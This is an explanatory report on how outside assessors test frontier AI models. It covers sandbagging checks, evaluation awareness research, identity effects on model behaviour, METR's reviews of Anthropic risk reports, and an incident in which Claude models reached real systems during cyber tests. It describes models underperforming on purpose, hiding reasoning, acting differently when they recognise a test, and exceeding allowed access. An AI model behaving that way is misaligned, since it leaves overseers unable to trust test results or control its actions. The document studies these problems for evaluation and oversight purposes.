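METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't described the training that was supposed to make sandbagging difficult. If that training concentrated on short tasks, the model might still be able to underperform on long ones. METR rated both objections as minor, but the second now looks stronger because training Oak on the wrong tasks in the auditing game revealed nothing about its hacking.

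### What each level of access can support

An assessor who reports "no sign of sandbagging" should say which checks they ran, because the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how much access they had.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Ask questions and try many prompts | The model can do at least this well with its safeguards on |
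| The model's full reasoning and a version that rarely refuses | Look for a decision to underperform | The model didn't openly plan to underperform, and refusals don't explain the score |
| The weights | Probe activations and add noise | These tools found no further sign of deception, though they can miss it |
| Further training, with correct answers, computing power and a comparison model | Train on the tested task and run the test again | The model probably can't do much better on this kind of task, unless it resists training |
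| The developer's training records and staff | Check for deliberate or accidental suppression | The developer probably didn't cause the low score |

The first two levels can't rule out a hidden ability, however many questions the assessor asks. Training comes closest to ruling one out, but only for the tasks it covers. An assessor who has trained a model on hacking exercises and seen no improvement still knows very little about whether the model has a hidden ability in biology.

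A developer that won't share its weights can still allow the strongest of these checks on its own computers. The assessor would choose the tasks and supply the worked answers, and the developer would run the training and return the new scores. The assessor would also need a way to confirm that the developer had trained the model it plans to release, because a weaker substitute would show no improvement either.

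## Evaluation awareness: AI models that recognise a test

In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models, two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) without substantial further experiments. It declined to give a formal assessment, and in a joint summary Apollo and Anthropic warned readers not to treat the testing as evidence that the model is aligned or misaligned.

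Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that ability into their cars' software, but language models seem to pick it up in training without anyone intending it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites Apollo's decision as a case where awareness made an evaluator's tests unreliable. In its summary, Apollo also mentions that the experiments it wanted would have taken a lot of time. Anthropic had supplied the second version on 26 January and released the model in February. Apollo could truthfully have reported only that it found nothing flagrant, but many readers would have taken that for a pass.

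The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and did report its findings. It saw no attempts to sabotage safety research, though it warned that evaluation awareness complicated the result. It also compared the awareness of three Claude models:

| Model | Mentioned a test unprompted | Recognised a single test when asked | Picked the test out of a pair |
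|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% | 80% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests, but it remarked on being tested four-fifths less often, so counting only the remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen. Opus 4.6 made such remarks often in Apollo's tests but rarely in the institute's, so the rate also depends heavily on the test.

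### Asking, reading and looking inside

The simplest way to measure awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Any outsider who can query the model can do this. But the question introduces the idea of a test, and the answer doesn't reveal whether the model suspected one while it was working. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats the result as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which the paper did not check.

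Assessors can also read the model's written reasoning, usually with a second AI model that searches for remarks such as "this might be a test". This picks up unprompted suspicion but misses any that the model doesn't write down, so it gives only a lower limit on how often the model suspects a test. Outsiders may not see the reasoning at all. *Propensity Inference* (2026) leaves some models out of this analysis because their reasoning was unavailable or available only in summary. The reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there.

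The remaining method is to train a classifier on the model's activations, like the probes in the auditing game. Heidari and colleagues did this with 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one was framed as coming from a real user and the other from an evaluator. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences to get a direction that represents "real use rather than test". To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction.

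Researchers usually score such a classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In all six open models that Heidari and colleagues examined, the classifier scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts that the classifier rated most test-like were hardly more likely than others to make a model remark on being tested.

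This mismatch could mean that the models recognised tests silently, or that the classifier was measuring something else. To find out, a researcher needs to know when a model really has recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create a model that would reveal this:

1. They wrote about 164,000 fictional documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test.
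2. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the documents, and it began to use the symbol.
3. They trained it further to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning, while still printing the symbol in its answer.
4. They applied existing detection tools to its activations before the symbol appeared, and checked whether the tools could predict it.

None of the tools could do so reliably. They included ten classifiers of the kind just described, and another AI model trained to answer questions about activations.

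This is a serious warning about the method, but the symbol is also an imperfect record of awareness. It appeared in nearly every answer to a multiple-choice exam but in only 0.2% of answers to a set of staged workplace scenarios. Suspicion had appeared in the original model's output in 13.5% of those scenarios. The trained model may have learned to print the symbol mainly when a question looks like an exam. If so, the symbol tracks something narrower than awareness, and that is what the tools failed to predict.

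### EvalDetectBench and its scores

Li and colleagues trace the first hint of evaluation awareness to 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated during a task that someone had planted part of the text as a joke or to check its attention. Needham and colleagues first measured evaluation awareness systematically in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models reached an AUROC of 0.83 in recognising tests overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, using tools over many steps.

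EvalDetectBench updates that work. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from other sources, mostly coding sessions and chats with real users. Li and colleagues show a model each transcript and ask up to five questions from a pool of 20. Most questions mention evaluation directly, but a few are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. The share of answers that point to a test is the model's suspicion score for that transcript. The researchers choose the questions separately for each model, because a set that works well on one model can do little better than guessing on another.

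| Developer | Oldest model tested | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.78 | GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 |

Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Newer models did better within each company, although Haiku is also Anthropic's smaller, cheaper line, so age doesn't explain that whole gap. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, so it doesn't cover later ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested, which it doesn't always put into words.

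The scores depend a good deal on the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind two sets of realistic work tasks, it classed at most 5% of them as evaluations, but it classed more than 89% as evaluations when asked where the same transcripts came from. Models also differ in what they treat as a clue. One spreadsheet task included a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that people review work in real workplaces too.

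Some apparent awareness is only sensitivity to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on chat transcripts, and the best scored 0.71 at recognising tests, against 0.82 for people. The best score fell to 0.62 on prompts where some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, and several models that had done well dropped to about the level of guessing. These models were fairly small, and leading models may rely less on format. This is mildly good news for an assessor, because the format of a test is easy to change.

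### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so evaluation awareness spoils the test only if it changes the model's behaviour.

The most direct evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations, or subtract it, while the model is writing. If the direction represents "this is a test", subtracting it should make the model act as though nobody were testing it. Anthropic subtracted such a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations in staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in some cases the model became more likely to take misaligned actions. Those scenarios had therefore made the model look safer than it was.

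Nayan and colleagues got the opposite result with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Steering it towards "real use" reduced its compliance with harmful requests, and steering it towards "test" increased it, by about 7.5 percentage points in each direction. Steering it in random directions had no such effect, so the changes weren't simply the result of disturbing the model. A model may behave worse in a test because it treats the situation as make-believe. When the researchers told the models that a situation was hypothetical, one model complied with 30 percentage points more of the harmful requests. But average compliance across 35 models fell from 18% to 13% when the researchers said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12% when they said that the situation was real. Assessors therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

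Other researchers have edited the written reasoning instead of the activations. Donnelly and colleagues summarise two studies that seem to conflict. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. In 2026 Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

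Both results can be right, because the two studies used different models and looked at different behaviour. A model may have more reason to adjust a covert action than an ordinary answer. Deleting a model's remark about being tested also doesn't stop it from recognising the test. The study by Knecht and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the remarks themselves have little effect on behaviour in open models, but weaker evidence that recognition doesn't matter.

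Nayan and colleagues also tested whether six measures of awareness were correlated across their models, including how well a model identified tests, how clearly its activations distinguished tests from real use, and how easily a change of framing altered its safety behaviour. Only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. In that pair, models that were better at identifying tests were less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests. With no more than 36 models in each comparison, the study could have missed moderate correlations. Even so, a developer that publishes a single "awareness score" gives readers very little information about whether its other test results can be trusted.

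### How much awareness a test can survive

A test can still be useful if the model recognises only some of its scenarios as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If an assessor runs 1,000 scenarios and the model recognises 45% of them, the other 550 can still reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none is only about 0.4%. If the model recognises 95%, only 50 scenarios can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 60%.

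The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every scenario, which is too optimistic. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that clear signs of awareness appeared mainly in scenarios designed to look like tests and in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it. Everyday behaviour may therefore be fairly easy to test, while the rare disasters that worry people most are the hardest to stage convincingly.

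A model could hide misbehaviour without being good at spotting tests. It could behave well unless it was nearly certain that the situation was real, much as Volkswagen's software assumed a test until something ruled one out. The UK AI Security Institute listed this possibility among the limits of its work on Opus 4.6. A low awareness score gives little protection against such a model, because a model that is usually poor at telling tests from real use may still occasionally be certain that it is in real use.

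### When the model knows who is asking

A model can also pick up clues about the person it is working for. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text that the model reads. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for the research organisation Transluce, tested whether this matters.

They put together four groups of 70 user identities: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each identity had a name, an email address and a short professional background. Claude did four tasks for every user, with about 100 questions in each. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. The questions were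 the same for every user, so any consistent difference had to come from the user's identity.

| Measure | Average change for well-known AI figures, compared with ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it predicted | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade given to an answer | 0.11 points lower, out of 10 |
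| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | 4 percentage points higher |
| Refusals of borderline requests | About the same |

These effects are small, and a change of one or two points would hardly affect a judgement of a model's safety. Some individuals had larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5 points, and its responses to borderline requests showed suspicion 7.3 points less often. Claude was 14 points more suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry.

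The researchers then ran two of the tasks, self-prediction and grading, on 24 models from several developers, comparing Askell with four invented users. Of these models, 22 expressed less confidence when the user was Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. In the newest GPT and Claude models, fewer than 3% of the reasoning traces mentioned the user's identity or a possible test, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have exposed the effect.

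The study probably overstates how widely such effects occur. Zhong and colleagues piloted more tasks and expanded only those that showed an effect. The dropped tasks mostly had clear right answers, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model cheating. The researchers also mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they grade, rather than how well they do important work. The effects may matter little to an assessor who counts how many hacking exercises a model solves.

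An alignment assessor whom the model recognises has more reason for concern, because many alignment tests examine the kind of judgement that changed here. In another experiment, the researchers invented 32 employees of AI companies and varied their job descriptions. When the description mentioned testing models for misalignment, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points on average, more than it did for famous names. For some of these people, Claude mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 48% of responses. An evaluator's email domain or folder name could have a similar effect.

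Assessors can check whether a model behaves differently when it sees their name by running part of a test twice, once under that name and once as an ordinary user. If the results match, they can stop worrying about this for that test. They can also work under neutral names, but that is harder when they need special access, because a developer will give an unrestricted model only to people it knows. The developer would then have to keep the assessor's name out of everything the model reads.

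### What assessors can do without help

An outsider can make tests more realistic by removing notes about grading, varying the format and using believable names and files. An assessor could also use EvalDetectBench to score a new test before relying on it, and drop the scenarios that models recognise most easily. Repeating the study's experiments cost about $2,600, which even a small organisation can afford.

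Assessors can't easily tell when a test is realistic enough. If a model stops calling the scenarios tests, it may no longer recognise them as tests, or it may still recognise them without mentioning it. Nayan and colleagues recommend giving the model two matched versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and comparing its behaviour. This is a better check than asking the model, because it directly measures the behaviour the assessor cares about. But it can't reveal a difference if the model recognises both versions as tests.

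Developers' own tests have the same weakness. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. According to the company's document, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three types as tests. Anthropic knew how the model was built, but that didn't make the scenarios any more convincing. A developer does have records and tools that an outsider lacks.

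### Replaying real work

Giving the model tasks that people really wanted done is the closest equivalent to driving a diesel car on an ordinary road. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

An outsider could not have assembled that test. Public collections of chats are old or unrepresentative, and models may have seen them in training. A developer could let an assessor design the checks and run them on private data without handing over users' conversations. The assessor would then need a way to confirm that the developer hadn't removed awkward cases.

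Tests built from real tasks also have limits. Staff at an AI company asking for code are a narrow sample of users, and hardly any of their tasks will give the model a chance to do something catastrophic. The model may also recognise a replayed conversation as a test, because the original user's files and tools are usually missing and earlier replies may come from a different model. Li and colleagues found that the earlier model's style still affected suspicion scores after they regenerated the last nine messages. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its alignment results. Monitoring the model in actual use avoids this problem, but it can only find faults once people are already relying on the model.

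### Turning down the signal

An assessor with access to a model's activations can repeat a test while suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. If behaviour gets worse, the original result was too favourable. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included such experiments and also measured awareness that the model didn't express. According to a third-party summary, those measurements suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model suspected it was being tested.

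Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that outside evaluators of closed models generally can't do this steering because they can't access the internals. The developer could do it for them, but the evaluators would have to trust that it had found the right direction and steered strongly enough. If the steering is too weak, the model may still recognise the test. Strong steering can also damage the model. One of the models Heidari and colleagues steered began returning empty answers at some settings.

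Unchanged behaviour under steering is therefore ambiguous. The model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have missed the signal. The second is a real possibility, given how badly the detection tools did on the model trained to print a symbol. An assessor should ask for results at several strengths, a comparison with random directions, and evidence that the steered model still does ordinary work properly. A clear change in behaviour is much easier to interpret, provided the random directions don't produce it too.

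### Reading the training records

A low rate of remarks about being tested is reassuring only if nobody has trained the model to stop making them. Donnelly and colleagues showed that training can suppress these remarks. In its reasoning about one set of harmful requests, the original model mentioned suspecting a test 14% of the time, and the retrained model did so 0.5% of the time. They suppressed the remarks deliberately, but a developer might do so by accident if it rewarded reasoning that sticks to the task.

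Training records could also show whether a model had practised on scenarios like the assessor's. In September 2026 OpenAI added a note to its document on GPT-6 Astra clarifying which alignment tests it had built after training and how one staged scenario related to the training. This helps readers judge whether good behaviour in a test is likely to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would also let an assessor see when awareness appeared. Li and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

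Even complete records show only what went into the model. Much of a model's knowledge of tests may come from ordinary text, including published research on how to test AI models, and no developer can read all of it. Heidari and colleagues found that two Olmo models already distinguished internally between tests and real use before their developers had trained them to act as assistants. An assessor with the records could rule out some causes of test awareness, but would still have to test whether the finished model acts on it.

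## METR and Anthropic: from reading a report to working inside the company

In August 2025 Anthropic sent a draft document to a small team at METR, the non-profit evaluator. Fourteen months later Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, workspace in its offices and access to internal tools.

The draft was a risk report, a document in which an AI developer makes a case, with evidence, for how large the risks from its models are. By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It agreed every time that the risk was low, but often thought Anthropic had argued for this badly. METR's access also varied a lot between reviews and didn't always increase.

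| Review published | What METR had to go on | Its view of the risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, checklist, follow-up answers, one staff interview | Very low | The model might hide bad intentions without ever writing them down |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, other materials, answers to questions | Very low but not negligible | The model may have recognised the alignment tests |
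| May 2026 | Report and other non-public materials | Very low | Anthropic's evidence didn't support the conclusion |
| 20 October 2026 | Internal report only | Low | The evidence couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | Private report, eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Low | The models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

### A checklist and one interview

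Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

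METR received the full text, an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from the alignment tests. It could also ask Apollo Research what it had seen in an early version of the model. Then it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny, with a short explanation for each. They included:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores on the abilities in question.
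- The written reasoning that METR saw was the model's real reasoning, which nobody had summarised or trained to look innocent.
- The model had never underperformed on purpose during training, as far as monitoring could tell.
- METR had the tools and settings it needed to get the best performance that Anthropic itself had seen.

A checklist like this takes little effort and addresses a problem that more testing can't solve, because outsiders can't tell from a model's responses how its developer trained it. METR asked Anthropic to let employees review the company's answers to the checklist, so they would have a chance to expose a false one. METR couldn't publish the answers, so the public knows only the questions.

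METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its internal chat, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed only one interview, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong and would admit it, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing the error, and ten would have an 89% chance.

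The checklist did expose one error without an interview. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions, or remarks about being tested, out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in its document on Claude Haiku 4.5.

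Anthropic seems not to have known this, and it found out because someone outside the company asked a precise question. METR thought the correction weakened the second claim, since a model might conceal simple bad intentions by something like instinct. It still accepted the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much harm.

METR couldn't directly verify some of Anthropic's answers, including its estimates of "effective compute", which express how much more computing power a new model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same. Those estimates were part of the evidence that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

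Under the confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could check METR's review before publication. Both informally understood that the check was to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions in Anthropic's own public report. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified by commercial secrecy or the danger of misuse. This assessment is useful to readers because they can't see what was removed.

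### Right answer, wrong reasons

An early draft of METR's first review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in the meantime. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but readers could not see how good it had been before METR reviewed it.

METR changed this in 2026. For each of its next two reviews, it published one version on Anthropic's report as first received and another on the revised report, and it told readers to rely on the first version. This lets readers judge Anthropic's unaided work.

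The March 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Apollo had declined to assess formally. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had kept out of the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Like Apollo, METR worried that the model had recognised the alignment tests. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence wasn't available to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

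In May METR went further and criticized a survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used as part of its evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR objected that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and people are poor at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

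In this case, the conclusion held up because of public evidence, not the non-public material that METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* mentions. A poor argument matters even when its conclusion is correct, because the developer will use the argument again for the next model, when the conclusion may be false. METR had also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically long before automating all of it, and Anthropic's next report had trouble with that point.

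Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had the least information. They worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither, even though the reviewers called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

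Even this limited access led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they saw examples that the company had withheld from the public report.

A veto is a problem even if the developer never uses it, because the public sees only the reviews that weren't vetoed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four AI companies, had a similar weakness, because any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason and readers wouldn't necessarily have been told. METR marked redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. Companies probably agreed to take part because of these terms, but the terms also recreate the doubt that lets a developer hide a bad result, since readers can't tell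 that developer from one with none.

### Six people in the office

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

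METR supplied the first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its employees. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and have them publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture.

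*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore say publicly that it disagrees with Anthropic, but it may not be able to publish the findings that explain why.

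A developer has some reason to be careful about what it shares outside the company. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company equipment reduces the risk of theft, and the public loses nothing by it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures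 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Nothing in the public sentence was false, since a best estimate of 1.97 is below 2. But suppose the typical error in such an estimate is 15%, which is optimistic for something so hard to measure, and is equally likely to be in either direction. Then the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but it would still be much higher than "not yet" suggests. This is a mild form of selective disclosure, because the company published which side of the threshold it thought it was on but not how close it was.

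Anthropic's public report did contain a warning. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that the company had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that the models did too well for the tests to measure further progress. But commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for the report's wording. It's hard to see what a competitor could do with "roughly two" that it couldn't do with "less than two". Anthropic also had the right to redact the 1.97 when METR published it, and chose not to.

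The number mattered because Anthropic's safety rules include an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment in November and thought Anthropic had crossed it, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

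Anthropic also wrote the threshold. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated the threshold since the previous report, and that one of its models, Claude, had reviewed another part of the risk assessment. A developer that sets a requirement, revises it and judges whether it has complied is assessing itself at every step. An outsider who is allowed to check only the final judgment may miss the most important step.

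### Eleven weeks of data

METR didn't want to rely on Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up, so it made its own. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR figures on its model training, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. It also let METR interview the staff who could explain this information. Most of that period came before the announcement about embedded evaluators. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access was still better than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic didn't offer it the chance.

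Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow for a stretch before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look bigger than it was.

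Access to newer, unreleased models made it harder to argue that the acceleration was a single jump with no lasting change. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the public models alone still left room for that argument. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

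METR's "twice" is the pace of progress relative to an earlier period, while the factor of 2 in Anthropic's report is relative to what its research would be without AI. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the increase in pace. Without AI, the pace would then be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI was speeding things up by a factor of about 1.7. The full effect should be larger, because AI had already helped somewhat in the earlier period. The two estimates are therefore quite compatible, and neither is precise enough to settle whether the speed-up was above or below 2.

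Asking the staff wouldn't have settled it either. In informal polls in the company's chat, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may not produce anything useful.

### Reading around the redactions

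METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it cut confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. Some of these are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, which is a pity because whether progress keeps accelerating is probably the most important question.

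Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

This argument is stronger for AI than it would be for an ordinary product. If the worry is that AI companies are moving too fast, publishing instructions for moving faster would be counterproductive. But the same argument could also be used to withhold nearly everything an outsider would need to disagree with METR. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

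Readers can still tell where evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is, because METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In the four-company pilot, readers often couldn't tell this. They can also redo the benchmark analysis, which fits anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold acceleration. METR's confidence in "about twice" must therefore come partly from evidence that readers can't see.

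Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public case. That may be so, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. It seems safer to assume that the redacted material supports the same broad range than to assume that it is decisive.

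The finding would be easier to weigh if we knew which result Anthropic preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Fast progress may please investors and alarm regulators. A finding from a reviewer the company had invited in would be more convincing if it clearly hurt the company, but it is hard to tell whether this one did.

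### What Anthropic didn't know

Anthropic often knew more than METR, but it didn't always know enough. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

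Anthropic had found the three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR in August when they noticed a set that the search had missed. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident. It dated from January 2026, and the model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

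Preparing the files for METR led Anthropic to notice a gap in its own search before METR had found anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

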